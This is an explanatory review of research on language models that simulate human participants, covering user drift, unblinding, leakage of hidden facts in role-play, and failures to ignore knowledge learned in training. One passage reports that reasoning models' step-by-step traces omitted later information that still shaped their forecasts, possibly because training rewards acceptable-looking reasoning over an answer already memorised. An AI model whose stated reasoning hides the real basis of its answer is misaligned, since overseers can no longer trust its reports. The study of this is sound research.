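The researchers wanted P(Y | do(D)), which in causal inference notation is the probability of a purchase Y when someone sets the price to D. A prompt that only states the price could equally be read as a request for P(Y | D), the probability of a purchase when the price happens to be D. The two can differ because in ordinary life a high price often goes with other things, such as high prices for competing products. Models learn mostly from records of ordinary life, so they are likely to estimate P(Y | D).

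Gui and Toubia argue that a better model would not solve this problem. If two questions have different correct answers and the researcher uses the same prompt for both, any answer to that prompt must be wrong for at least one of them. This is a strong argument against an ambiguous prompt, but it doesn't show how large the error will be. A model could still guess which question the researcher meant.

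*The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports related problems with newer models. In a randomised experiment, the people in both groups come from the same distribution, but in a simulation, the characteristics that the prompt leaves unspecified can depend on the treatment. Changing the treatment can therefore also change who is answering. The researchers call this user drift.

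To detect this drift, Lin and colleagues asked simulated people about things that the treatment should not change, such as their race or citizenship. In one experiment, the treatment was a leading statement before a political survey question. In others, it was a conversation with an assistant that either praised or criticized a book or film. For most models, these answers differed between treatments, and the size of the difference varied by setting. The two smallest and oldest models showed very little drift in the film conversations, which Lin and colleagues attribute to a weaker ability to infer missing details. However, one of them, Gemma 3 4B, drifted the most in the survey, so it is not clear that the problem grows with ability.

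### Filling the gaps or revealing the design

Stating the missing facts keeps the model from guessing them, but it can also give those facts too much weight. Adding demographic details brought Gui and Toubia's results closer to people's but did not fix them. Adding a competing product's price made that price the deciding factor. In their Coca-Cola example, simulated customers bought the drink whenever it cost no more than the competitor and never when it cost more, although real shoppers often don't check the other price.

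Gui and Toubia also increased the number of personal characteristics in the prompt from 14 to 30. The error fell at first and then rose. They suggest that the model gave too much weight to characteristics that would hardly matter to a real shopper. Adding a fact to the prompt keeps the model from inventing it, but can also lead the model to overemphasize it.

Lin and colleagues had more success with facts chosen for the experiment. They asked the simulated person for a missing characteristic after each treatment, picked one of the answers at random, and added it to the persona for both treatments. Adding region, income, education and marital status at first increased the drift for several models in the survey, so a more detailed persona is not always a better control. Adding answers to questions closely related to the treatment and the outcome usually reduced the drift. The study had no human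 treatment effects for comparison, so it shows that the simulated groups became more alike, but not that the estimated effects became more accurate.

Gui and Toubia's remedy, which they call unblinding, is to tell the model about the experiment. They revise the prompt to state that the price is drawn at random from a given range, and that the customer sees only one price and does not know about the experiment's design. This reduced the error by between 1 percent and more than 60 percent across several generations of GPT models.

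They also tried it with a model trained further on people's answers about three groups of products and tested on a fourth. In some versions they added Amazon purchase records, which were irrelevant to the experiment and didn't show when people decided not to buy. The table shows the average gap between simulated and human purchase probabilities for GPT-4o-mini.

| Further training | Tested with design hidden | Tested with design revealed |
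|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Survey, design hidden | 0.134 | 0.128 |
| Survey, design revealed | 0.130 | 0.113 |
| Survey and Amazon, design hidden | 0.233 | 0.126 |
| Survey and Amazon, design revealed | 0.145 | 0.120 |

Revealing the design helped in every row, but without further training the model was still wrong by about 40 percentage points on average. Training on human answers helped much more. Revealing the design helped a trained model most when the training data included the Amazon records, probably because the design indicated which data were relevant.

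The two prompts also gave the model different roles. The original told the model that it was a customer, while the revised one told it that it was an expert in predicting customer behaviour. Some of the improvement may come from asking the model to predict a customer's behaviour instead of acting as one. Testing the customer role with the design revealed, or the expert role with the design hidden, would separate the two effects.

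Revealing the design has drawbacks too. *From Prompts to Constructs* warns that it may change the decision process that the researcher is trying to simulate. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) describes a dilemma in which hiding the treatment can prevent the model from responding to the feature that would affect people, while revealing the design can make it respond to the experiment itself. An unblinded model has information about the design that human participants lack, so the simulation works only if that information does not affect the simulated customer's decision.

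## Showing the model information its role should not have

Unblinding means including a fact in the prompt while stating that the simulated person does not know it. Simulations with several characters often do this because a program keeps one record of what everyone has said and done, and passes the whole record to the model whenever a character has to speak. If the fact still changes the character's answer, the simulation has leakage, which means the model has used information that the simulated person should not have.

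### The curse of knowledge

People also find it hard to set aside what they know. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings* (Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber, 1989), one group of students read reports on eight companies and predicted each company's 1980 earnings. Other students read the same reports with the actual earnings included, and earned money for guessing what the first group had predicted.

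Let X be the earnings, I₀ the first group's information, and I₁ that information plus the actual earnings. The best forecasts from each are E(X | I₀) and E(X | I₁). Camerer and colleagues model an informed student's guess as

guess = w · E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X | I₀).

At w = 0, the student ignores the extra information, and at w = 1 the student assumes that everyone has it. If the first group predicted $3.00, the company earned $4.00 and an informed student guesses $3.40, then w is 0.4. The informed students' average guesses leaned towards the actual earnings, even though they were paid for accuracy. Telling them the right answer after each guess did not reduce the bias. Students who traded assets whose value depended on the first group's predictions showed about half as much bias.

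Warnings don't remove the bias either, according to a review by Ghrear, Birch and Bernstein (2016), *Outcome Knowledge and False Belief*. The bias also occurs outside forecasting. In the director task, a "director" who cannot see some of the objects tells a person which ones to pick. In *Error rate on the director's task*, people chose an object hidden from the director in 10 to 16 percent of trials when they had to take the director's view, but in only 3 percent when they could follow a simple rule. *Why are listeners sometimes (but not always) egocentric?* describes an earlier experiment in which people hid the object themselves and practised being the director, but did no better.

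### Pairs of scenes

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) is the most direct test of the same problem in role-playing models. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse, and a companion asks what the mechanics said. The model receives the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character knows, and has to answer as the character.

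A character might mention a warehouse by chance. Each of Zhang's 480 scenes therefore has a twin that differs only in the hidden object and place. Zhang's main measure is

net use = share of replies naming the scene's own fact − share naming the twin's fact.

A reply counts as naming the fact if it names either the object or the place. If 75 percent of replies name their own scene's fact and 5 percent name the twin's, net use is 70 percentage points. The subtraction cancels out guesses, because a model that doesn't use the hidden fact is as likely to guess "warehouse" in one version as in the other. When Zhang replaced the speech with noise, only 0.3 percent of replies named the hidden fact.

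A model that never repeated anything would have a net use of zero and be useless as a character. Zhang therefore also measured permitted use, which is how often the replies used the speech in scenes where the character could hear and understand it. In separate runs, each model had to translate the foreign sentence and state, out of character, whether the character could have heard and understood it.

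### What leaked

Zhang's main results cover 11 open-weight models with at most 40 billion parameters. Net use was 67 points when the prompt only listed the character's languages, and 72 points when it marked English speech as inaudible. No model was below 45 points in either case.

Misunderstanding explains little of this leakage. Ten of the 11 models correctly stated, in at least 87 percent of scenes, that the character could not understand the foreign speech. In the scenes where models got this right, net use was still 68 points. In one reply, the character claimed not to understand a word and then added, "Something about the parking lot, though." Two models often misread the mark for inaudible speech, so some of their leakage in those scenes was a mistake.

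Leakage occurred even when the companion did not ask for the content, but the amount depended on the question. Net use was 82 points when the companion asked what the others had said, 53 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it, and 50 when the companion asked what to do next.

A second experiment added actions that the character could not see and private messages that it could not read. Net use was 61 points for the actions, 72 for the messages, 75 for unheard speech and 36 for speech in an unknown language. Four of the models also had to choose which of two places the character would search. Switching the hidden fact from place B to place A raised the share of choices for A by 49 to 63 points, depending on why the character lacked the fact. A real person without the fact could not respond to the switch, so the correct treatment effect is zero. In a simulated experiment,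 such leakage would look like a large effect on behaviour.

The proprietary models did much better. The table shows net use in points when the companion asked what the others had said. On that question, the open-weight models averaged 82 points for foreign speech and 87 for unheard speech. The last two columns show unheard speech in the format of the second experiment, before and after Zhang changed four features of the prompt.

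| Model | Foreign speech | Unheard speech | Second format | Second format, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (open-weight) | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 | 67.2 |

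Of the six proprietary models, all but Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely leaked in the first experiment. All six used permitted speech in about 99 percent of replies, so the other five did not avoid leaks by staying silent. In the second format, Sonnet leaked almost nothing at first, but changing the four features raised its net use to 13 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from zero to 21. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1 point.

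The four changed features were the general instructions, the character description, the layout of the scene record and the wording of the question. None of these changes affected what the character could hear. In some open-weight models, changing one feature was enough to produce a large increase. The layout alone raised Gemma-4-31B from 0 to 62 points, and the character description alone raised Qwen3.8-27B from 9 to 68. Finding no leakage with one prompt therefore gives little assurance about a differently formatted one, at least until a researcher tests the same model with both.

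Zhang suggests that the leakage comes from fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports what a character failed to notice. A model that continues such a text writes as someone who has read the whole scene. Leakage was only 6 points lower when Zhang asked models to write the character's line as the scene's author instead of playing the character. This result fits the explanation, but Zhang did not examine the models' internal computations.

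### Flags, rules and longer thinking

The simplest remedy is to state more clearly which information the character lacks. Compared with listing the character's languages, flagging the speech as something the character did not understand lowered net use by 22 points, and stating that the character did not speak the language lowered it by 33. With that statement, six of the 11 models still had a net use between 39 and 69 points. In the second experiment, adding a written rule to the flag lowered net use by 18 to 38 points for unheard speech, unseen actions and private messages, but by only 4 for foreign speech.

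Longer thinking helped a few models a lot but most very little. At a high reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 26 to 3 points for foreign speech. Among seven open-weight models, thinking made no difference on average for foreign speech but lowered net use by 8.5 points for unheard speech, almost entirely because Qwen3.8-27B fell from 73 to 18. GLM-4.7-Flash leaked more foreign speech when it thought first.

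Tests with short stories also show that models can identify what a character knows without using it to predict what the character will do. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B identified characters' mental states 99.4 percent of the time but predicted their behaviour correctly only 28.9 percent of the time. Guessing between the two options would have scored 50 percent. Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised its behaviour score to 63.2 percent.

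In *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees?* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), models had to infer what a character knew. In one story, Mark throws a stick for his dog, and the dog finds an injured person deep in the bushes. Mark cannot see this, so he should look for the dog, but a model that uses the hidden fact will have him call an ambulance. Claude 4.5 Opus scored highest, at 69 percent, and GPT-5.4 scored 61 percent. Two people who answered 50 questions scored 92 percent. Telling the models to consider what the character knew raised their accuracy by 15 points on average, and the best model then reached 85 percent. More reasoning did not clearly help. The proprietary models in Zhang's study probably did better partly because the prompt marked the information their role should not have, and partly because they were newer.

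A stronger instruction can also make a model overcorrect. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it or hint at it, and asked for a story. The word never appeared in the stories. A second model then saw two stories and had to pick the one written with a given secret, so guessing would be right half the time. For stories by Claude Opus 4.6, it was right 78 percent of the time. When Opus was told to actively avoid anything associated with the word, the second model was right only 25 percent of the time, because Opus wrote stories so unlike the secret that the other story looked like a better match. For example, when told to hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man smashing plates and speeding.

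People have similar trouble keeping secrets. *Perspective-Taking in Referential Communication* describes an experiment in which speakers tried to keep a large square secret from a listener, yet often called the only square the listener could see "the small square".

A hidden fact leaks into a simulated decision whether the model uses it or steers away from it. If a character avoids the warehouse because the mirror is there, the hidden fact has still determined the choice. Net use can miss this in free conversation, since a reply that mentions neither fact scores zero. A choice between two places can reveal it, because the character would choose a place less often when the hidden fact puts the mirror there.

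### Filtering by perspective

Before the model answers, perspective filtering removes information the character could not have perceived. The model can do this filtering, or a program can do it using a record of who perceived what.

Zhang's list-first prompt has the model list what the character can perceive and understand, then answer from the list. It lowered net use by 65 percent on average and left permitted use almost unchanged. But it worked only when the list was correct. GLM-4.7-Flash named the hidden object or place in 91 percent of its lists for foreign speech, and six models often listed inaudible speech as something the character had heard. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß also tested a two-step prompt that first filters the story by perspective. This prompt was the best of their prompting methods in only one of 12 combinations of model and test.

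In the second experiment, Zhang compared several methods on six open-weight models. In the self-filter, the model rewrites the scene from the character's perspective. In the character view, a program keeps what the character can perceive and replaces each hidden event with what remains observable, such as "Alex appears to put something away." The table shows net use in points and the average permitted use.

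| Input | Unheard speech | Foreign speech | Unseen actions | Private messages | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole scene with a flag | 57 | 31 | 46 | 57 | 89% |
| Flag and written rule | 34 | 32 | 27 | 31 | 96% |
| Self-filter | 48 | 2 | 22 | 5 | 73% |
| Hidden events deleted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87% |
| Character view | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 87% |

The self-filter stopped most leaks of foreign speech and private messages, but it also removed much that the character should have known. For example, when someone spoke Japanese, Qwen3.8-27B kept only the fact that they had said something in Japanese, even for characters who understood the language.

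Across all 11 open-weight models, the character view lowered mean net use from 60.7 points to zero, as expected, since the models never received the hidden fact. Two other results are more informative: permitted use did not fall, and the hidden fact no longer affected where characters searched. Deleting hidden events also stopped the leakage, but characters then mentioned the observable part of an event in only 32 percent of replies, compared with 100 percent under the character view.

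The character view carefully omits information from the prompt, much as Zhou and colleagues did when they gave separate agents only their own characters' information. It requires an accurate record of what each character can perceive, and it cannot remove what the model learned in training. *Staying In Character* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to characters from books. Its program retrieves only the facts that a character could plausibly know, and the character declines to answer when those facts are not enough.

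### Would a person comply perfectly?

Zhang's study measures whether a model avoids using information its character should not have, but not whether the model's choices match human data. No people played the characters, and nobody recorded where people who didn't know the hidden fact would search. A model with zero net use of that fact could still search in places that hardly anyone would choose.

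Whether perfect compliance is human-like depends on whom the model is simulating. A fact should have no effect on the simulated choices of someone who never learned it. But a simulation of someone who knows the fact and has to predict what an uninformed person will do should include the curse of knowledge.

A task by the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom (2007) tests the second case. Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves. Her sister moves the violin to another container, then rearranges all the containers, putting a red one where the blue one was. Participants estimate how likely Vicki is to look first in each container. They gave the red container 23 percent when they didn't know where the violin was and 34 percent when they knew it was in the red one. The true effect is probably smaller. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief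 Reasoning?*, repeated the task in seven experiments and estimated an effect less than half as large. In their biggest experiment, with about 300 people per condition, participants gave the red container 17 percent when they didn't know where the violin was and 22 percent when they did.

Yongsatianchot gave the task to OpenAI models in a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). GPT-5 gave the blue container about 100 percent in every condition and showed no curse of knowledge. People in the 2007 study gave it 71 percent when they didn't know where the violin was and 59 percent when they knew it was in the red container. Most of the gap between GPT-5 and people therefore existed even without the extra knowledge. The older models made mistakes but did not show the human bias. GPT-4o gave the blue container 43 percent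 when the prompt did not state where the violin was and about 77 percent when it did, so the extra information improved its answers.

When Yongsatianchot asked GPT-5 to predict the average human answer instead, its estimate for the blue container fell to between 80 and 85 percent, which was closer to people's actual answers but still too high. About half of its reasoning traces mentioned earlier research in which 80 to 90 percent of people chose the original container, but those studies typically used only two containers. Between 15 and 21 percent of the traces mentioned that people's own knowledge would affect their answers.

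## Asking the model to ignore what it learned in training

Editing the prompt does not remove what a model has learned. Training stores knowledge in billions of numerical weights, and the same weights help to produce every answer, so nobody can simply switch off the ones that hold the result of an election. The easy alternative is to tell the model to act as if it did not know the result. This is simulated ignorance, as opposed to true ignorance, where the result was never in the training data.

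Suppose a researcher wants to simulate investors in 2007, who did not know that a financial crisis was coming. The researcher can instruct the model to use nothing from after 2007, and the model may never mention the crisis. But its knowledge of the crisis can still make it more likely to answer "sell", and the researcher cannot detect this from a single answer.

### Forecasting events that have already happened

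Forecasts make this kind of leakage measurable, because a forecaster who knows the outcome will be too accurate. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus. The outcomes of 201 questions came before the earliest training cutoff (the date a model's training data ends), so every model had probably seen them. The other 276 came after the latest cutoff. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023, which was before all the outcomes. The models therefore had to simulate ignorance only on the first group of questions, since they did not know the outcomes of the second.

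The Brier score measures the accuracy of a forecast. If p is the forecast probability and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

B = (p − y)².

A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

If the instruction worked, the average score would be the same for both groups of questions. It made the models less accurate on the earlier events, but closed only 48 percent of the gap overall. It closed 91 percent for business questions and 33 percent for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of widely reported events, such as elections, is harder to suppress because the training data mentions them often.

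Reading the models' reasoning would not have revealed the problem. When the models had to reason step by step under the cutoff instruction, about 98 percent of their reasoning traces did not mention later information, but their forecasts of the earlier events were still too good. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro estimated the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by the start of 2024. It started from a rough estimate of 10 to 20 percent based on past wars, then forecast 4 percent. A well-informed person could have gone that low in 2022, so the leak of later information is visible only in the average over many questions.

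The gap between the two groups of questions was 0.086 for the three reasoning models and 0.064 for the other six. With step-by-step prompting, the gaps were 0.097 and 0.067. Li and colleagues think that training rewards reasoning models both for following the instructions in their reasoning and for correct answers, so they learn to write acceptable reasoning that leads to an answer they have already memorized. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and the reasoning models may simply have memorized more outcomes.

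### Whether the later questions were harder

The gap could also appear without leakage if the later questions were harder. Li and colleagues checked this with questions about the last three months of 2024, which DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered but GPT-5.1's, ending in September 2024, did not. DeepSeek did better on these questions, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204. It was not the better forecaster in general, since it scored 0.23 to GPT-5.1's 0.21 on questions that neither model could have seen. Each model's accuracy also dropped sharply at its own training cutoff rather than at a shared date.

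DeepSeek's training data also contained more background news from late 2024, which could have helped even when it did not include the outcome. Using that news would be leakage too, because the prompt had ruled out everything after January 2023.

Human forecasters found the two groups of questions about equally hard. Their early forecasts on Metaculus scored 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones, while the models averaged about 0.11 and 0.24. The 0.11 probably comes from runs without the cutoff instruction, because the reported gaps between the two groups are smaller with it. Even the smallest gap, 0.064, is almost six times the human difference. The models were much more accurate than people on events they could have read about, but only about as accurate on later events, so a simulated forecaster from the past would be unrealistically accurate.

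The test may understate the leakage. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), an audit of forecasts about cancer trials, points out that an outcome can become knowable before the results are posted. Some of the later Metaculus questions may likewise have been nearly settled before the models' cutoffs.

### Facts, meanings and consequences

An instruction to ignore recent knowledge works better when the question asks for that knowledge directly. *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o on three kinds of item. The 675 factual items required an answer that was correct at an earlier date, such as who was president of the United States in 2022. The 303 semantic items required a word's older meaning, so with a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock. The 689 counterfactual items concerned the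 consequences of later events. A model told to know nothing after 2018 should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because the pandemic that delayed them to 2021 came after the cutoff.

The models succeeded on about 82.5 percent of the factual items, 70 percent of the semantic ones and 19.2 percent of the counterfactual ones. The semantic figure is less impressive than it looks because the test counted any shift towards the older meaning as a success, and a random change would go in that direction about half the time. The counterfactual items are the most relevant to simulated decisions, because simulated people mostly have to act as if they didn't know the hidden fact and rarely have to state it.

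Reasoning models did much better on the counterfactual items. DeepSeek-R1 scored about 71 percent and OpenAI's o3 about 51 percent. This seems to conflict with the forecasting results, in which reasoning models had the larger gaps. The format of the questions may explain the difference. The counterfactual items offered two answers, so a model that knew about the postponement could still work out that it was supposed to choose 2020. A forecast offers no such choice, so the model would have to estimate how uncertain it would have been if it hadn't known the outcome, which people also find hard.

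### Pupils who know too much

Teachers in training can practise on simulated pupils, which have to keep making a child's mistakes. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied what they call competence leakage, in which a simulated learner has knowledge or skills beyond its assigned profile. They examined 130 conversations between human teachers and simulated pupils about first-grade addition, third-grade subtraction and a fifth-grade science problem. Every conversation was chosen because it contained at least one departure from the profile, so the study does not measure how often leakage occurs overall.

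When the simulated pupils departed from their roles, they most often did so by knowing too much, for example by not showing a misconception they were supposed to have. This accounted for 36.5 percent of the departures in addition, 66.9 percent in subtraction and 55.4 percent in science. In roughly another 8 to 12 percent, the pupil was too aware of its own thinking, for example by recognising its misconception, or learned from the lesson when it was supposed to stay the same.

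Xu and colleagues then took questions on which GPT-5.3-chat had departed from the profile and asked them again in four ways. The table shows how often it departed from the profile again.

| How the model received the teacher's question | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| With the earlier conversation in the instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
| After a replay of the earlier conversation | 88.3% | 37.3% |
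| After a new version of the conversation, with fresh replies from the model | 70.0% | 33.3% |

The replayed conversations produced leaks more often than the new versions, possibly because they had already led to a leak once. But the new versions also produced more leaks than isolated questions, so testing a simulated pupil with single questions will probably underestimate how much it leaks in a lesson.

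More capable models generally leaked less, although the comparison is unfair to GPT-5.3-chat because all the questions came from its failures. Setting GPT-5.5 to reason at length lowered leakage slightly for isolated questions but raised it in conversations. As with the forecasts, more reasoning did not reliably suppress knowledge.

### Removing the knowledge

Machine unlearning changes a model's weights so that it can no longer use certain knowledge. In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) tried to turn Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, into a beginner Python programmer. They collected 2,074 multiple-choice questions on 22 topics and chose 16 topics for the model to forget. They replaced each correct answer on those topics with three plausible wrong ones and trained the model towards these. They used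 other questions, mostly on the remaining topics, to preserve the rest of its knowledge.

The original model answered about 85 percent of the test questions correctly. It scored around 75 percent after unlearning with 10 percent of the questions on the chosen topics, and below 50 percent after unlearning with 40 percent or more. The test questions were not among those used for unlearning, so the model had lost more than the answers to those specific questions. Further training on the forgotten questions restored some but not all of the knowledge, as did explanations from a second model acting as a coach.

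A low score doesn't show that the model understands a topic as a beginner would. Beginners tend to make particular mistakes for particular reasons, and training a model to give plausible wrong answers may not reproduce those mistakes. Comparing the model's wrong answers with those of real beginners would show whether it does. The method also requires access to the model's weights and a list of questions covering what it should forget. Such a list is feasible for Python topics but hard to write for something like "everything that happened after 2007".

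### The experiment as leaked knowledge

Participants in a psychology experiment usually don't know what earlier participants did, but a language model may have read the original paper, the textbook summary and several replications. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that models could recall the items and scoring rules of four widely used questionnaires and adjust their answers to reach a target score. A human-like result may therefore come from memory, the risk Gao and colleagues checked for in the 11–20 game.

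Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, varied whether the prompt named Solomon Asch's conformity experiment. In that experiment, a participant says which of three lines matches another line, after several actors give the same wrong answer. People go along with the actors about 37 percent of the time. When the prompt presented the line matching as a routine task, none of the three open-weight models conformed. When it said the model was in a replication of Asch's experiment, gpt-oss-120B conformed 83.3 percent of the time, while the two Llama models still almost never did. In some replies, gpt-oss-120B gave the correct line and then said it would follow the group.

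Bose also replaced the lines with invented symbols, which the model could not have seen in a textbook. When told which experiment it was in, gpt-oss-120B conformed 39.2 percent of the time with the symbols, close to the human rate. This should not count as a success, because the model conformed only when it was told the experiment's name.

In one problem, naming the experiment raised the framing effect in gpt-oss-120B's choices from 0.02 to 0.62, compared with about 0.50 for people. The effect was larger, 0.79, in an invented scenario, so the model wasn't just repeating the published numbers. It may have learned the general pattern that people in framing experiments prefer the sure option for gains and the gamble for losses. The prompt's label could also have worked as a hint about what to do. Giving the model the wrong label would help separate these explanations, but Bose did not try that.

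Gpt-oss-120B did not always reproduce famous results it had learned about in training. It showed almost no sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue a failing project because of money already spent, whether or not the prompt named the effect. What it had learned also removed a bias that people have. When people estimate a real quantity after seeing an unrelated number, their estimates move about half of the way towards that number, but the model gave the answer it had learned, regardless of the number. For invented quantities, it returned roughly the number it had been shown, which was the only information it had. Apart from the Asch task, these results come from a single model.

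### Thirty reworded moral scenarios

Another way to test for memory is to change a familiar task slightly. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's moral ratings of 464 short scenarios and people's ratings. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words, sometimes only one letter, to give them a very different meaning. For example, "Person X cut the beard off of a local elder to shame ..." became "to shave him". They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and gave both versions to four models.

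People's average rating of the beard scenario rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from −3.90 to −3.82. People approved of a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners (2.60) but disapproved of one to release rightfully convicted prisoners (−1.35). GPT-4o-mini rated both positively and almost equally. The table shows the results for all 30 scenarios.

| Raters | Correlation with people, original wording | Correlation with people, new wording | Average change in rating |
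|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

Centaur's extra training on psychology experiments gave it no clear advantage over Llama 3.1 70B.

The correlations for the original wording were not strong evidence of human-like judgement. People's average ratings of the 30 original scenarios were all about 2 points or more from neutral, so people judged each act clearly good or clearly bad. A model that gave every good act a 4 and every bad act a −4 would have a correlation of 0.99 with people's ratings. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes the same problem in a study of 60 situations rated by 940 people. ChatGPT's ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from them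 in 52 of the 60 situations. In the reworded scenarios, many of the averages were close to neutral, which makes a high correlation harder to reach. The fall from 0.99 to between 0.46 and 0.64 therefore exaggerates how much worse the models became.

The average change in rating does not have this problem, and it shows that the models reacted too little to the new meaning. Memory of the published scenarios would explain this, but so would responding to the general look of a sentence and missing the changed word. Schröder and colleagues argue that models generalise to similar text more than to similar meaning, which covers both explanations. All four models are old and fairly weak by current standards, and a newer one might well distinguish "shame" from "shave".

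A much larger comparison found little sign that recognising a study helps. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 258 experiments on common-sense reasoning and compared their answers with people's. They also asked models to name the source paper for each of 175 studies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29 and Claude Opus 4.7 for 5. Gemini's answers fitted the human data only slightly better when its title was closer to the real one, and the correlation of 0.11 was not significantly different from zero. With this many studies, the true correlation could still be around 0.25, and a model can know a result without knowing the paper's title. But if the models were answering from memory of the results, their answers should have fitted the human data better. The best model explained 59 percent of the variation in people's average answers to the text experiments, while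 other people's answers explained 93 percent.

Most of these experiments are far less famous than Asch's, which may explain the different findings. Memory is most likely to affect a model's answers on textbook studies. Researchers can reduce this risk by leaving out the study's name and changing the surface details, but they then need human results for the new version as a comparison.

### Models whose training data stops early

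A model trained only on text from before a certain date has no information about what came later, as long as the texts are dated correctly. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books. Turning such a model into an assistant is difficult because ordinary training examples are modern. Luo and colleagues therefore built the example answers from passages written before 1913, using only words in the passage and a short list of common words such as "the" and "this". Claude, a modern model, wrote the first 1,000 questions for these answers, so some modern influence may remain despite human checks.

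They tested TypewriterLM and other historical models on 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained one of these other models, Talkie, on text from before 1931 (*Introducing talkie*, 2026). Under the strict standard, an answer had to give the correct year and some real information about the event, while the lenient standard did not require the year. These are the results for the versions trained to follow instructions.

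| Model | Last year of text | Earlier events, strict | Later events, strict | Later events, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% |

Very little leaked, but TypewriterLM also recalled few of the events it should have learned, so its low leakage partly reflects low ability. Talkie is the better demonstration because it recalled a third of the earlier events and almost none of the later ones, but Luo and colleagues note that it could name the American president of 1936. They traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals that the library had catalogued under the year of their first issue.

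The main drawback of models trained only on old text is that they are less capable. On an easy set of school science questions, TypewriterLM scored 43 percent and Talkie 56 percent, while Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scored 77 percent. Luo and colleagues tested knowledge and language, not decisions, so these results don't show whether a model with a 1913 training cutoff would choose between two gambles as people do.

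Other developers have made models with more recent cutoffs. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a family of small models, each trained on text up to a different year, the latest being 2024. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents similar models, including one trained and tuned only on text up to 1999. It recommends comparing them with ordinary models of the same size to estimate how much the ordinary ones gain from training on later text. The comparison is useful but rough, because models of the same size can also differ in general ability.

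A training cutoff can withhold only what people wrote after a certain date. It could produce a simulated investor who has never heard of the 2008 crisis, but not a simulated third-grader who struggles with subtraction, because books explained subtraction long before 1913.

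## An experiment that varied the role and the information together

Most experiments change either the role or the information. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (January 2026), Stephen Pilli and Vivek Nallur changed both and compared the results with the choices of 1,648 people. In a companion paper, they looked more closely at 1,100 of the same people, so that paper adds detail but no independent evidence.

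### The human study

The participants, most of whom lived in Britain, chatted with a scripted chatbot and then made one decision. The chatbot presented one of six problems, and the wording varied between participants. The first three problems tested framing, and the other three tested status quo bias.

- Risky choice: 100 people are trapped in a tunnel. One plan saves 25 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. The plans mention either the people saved or the people who die.
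- Attribute framing: a nearby restaurant has a rating of 6 out of 10 and a more distant one has 7. The distances are in miles or in minutes by bus.
- Goal framing: the options for a ten-mile trip are a car and public transport, with or without a note on how much carbon dioxide public transport saves.
- Budget allocation: this is the road safety problem, with a 60–40 or a 50–50 split as the existing arrangement.
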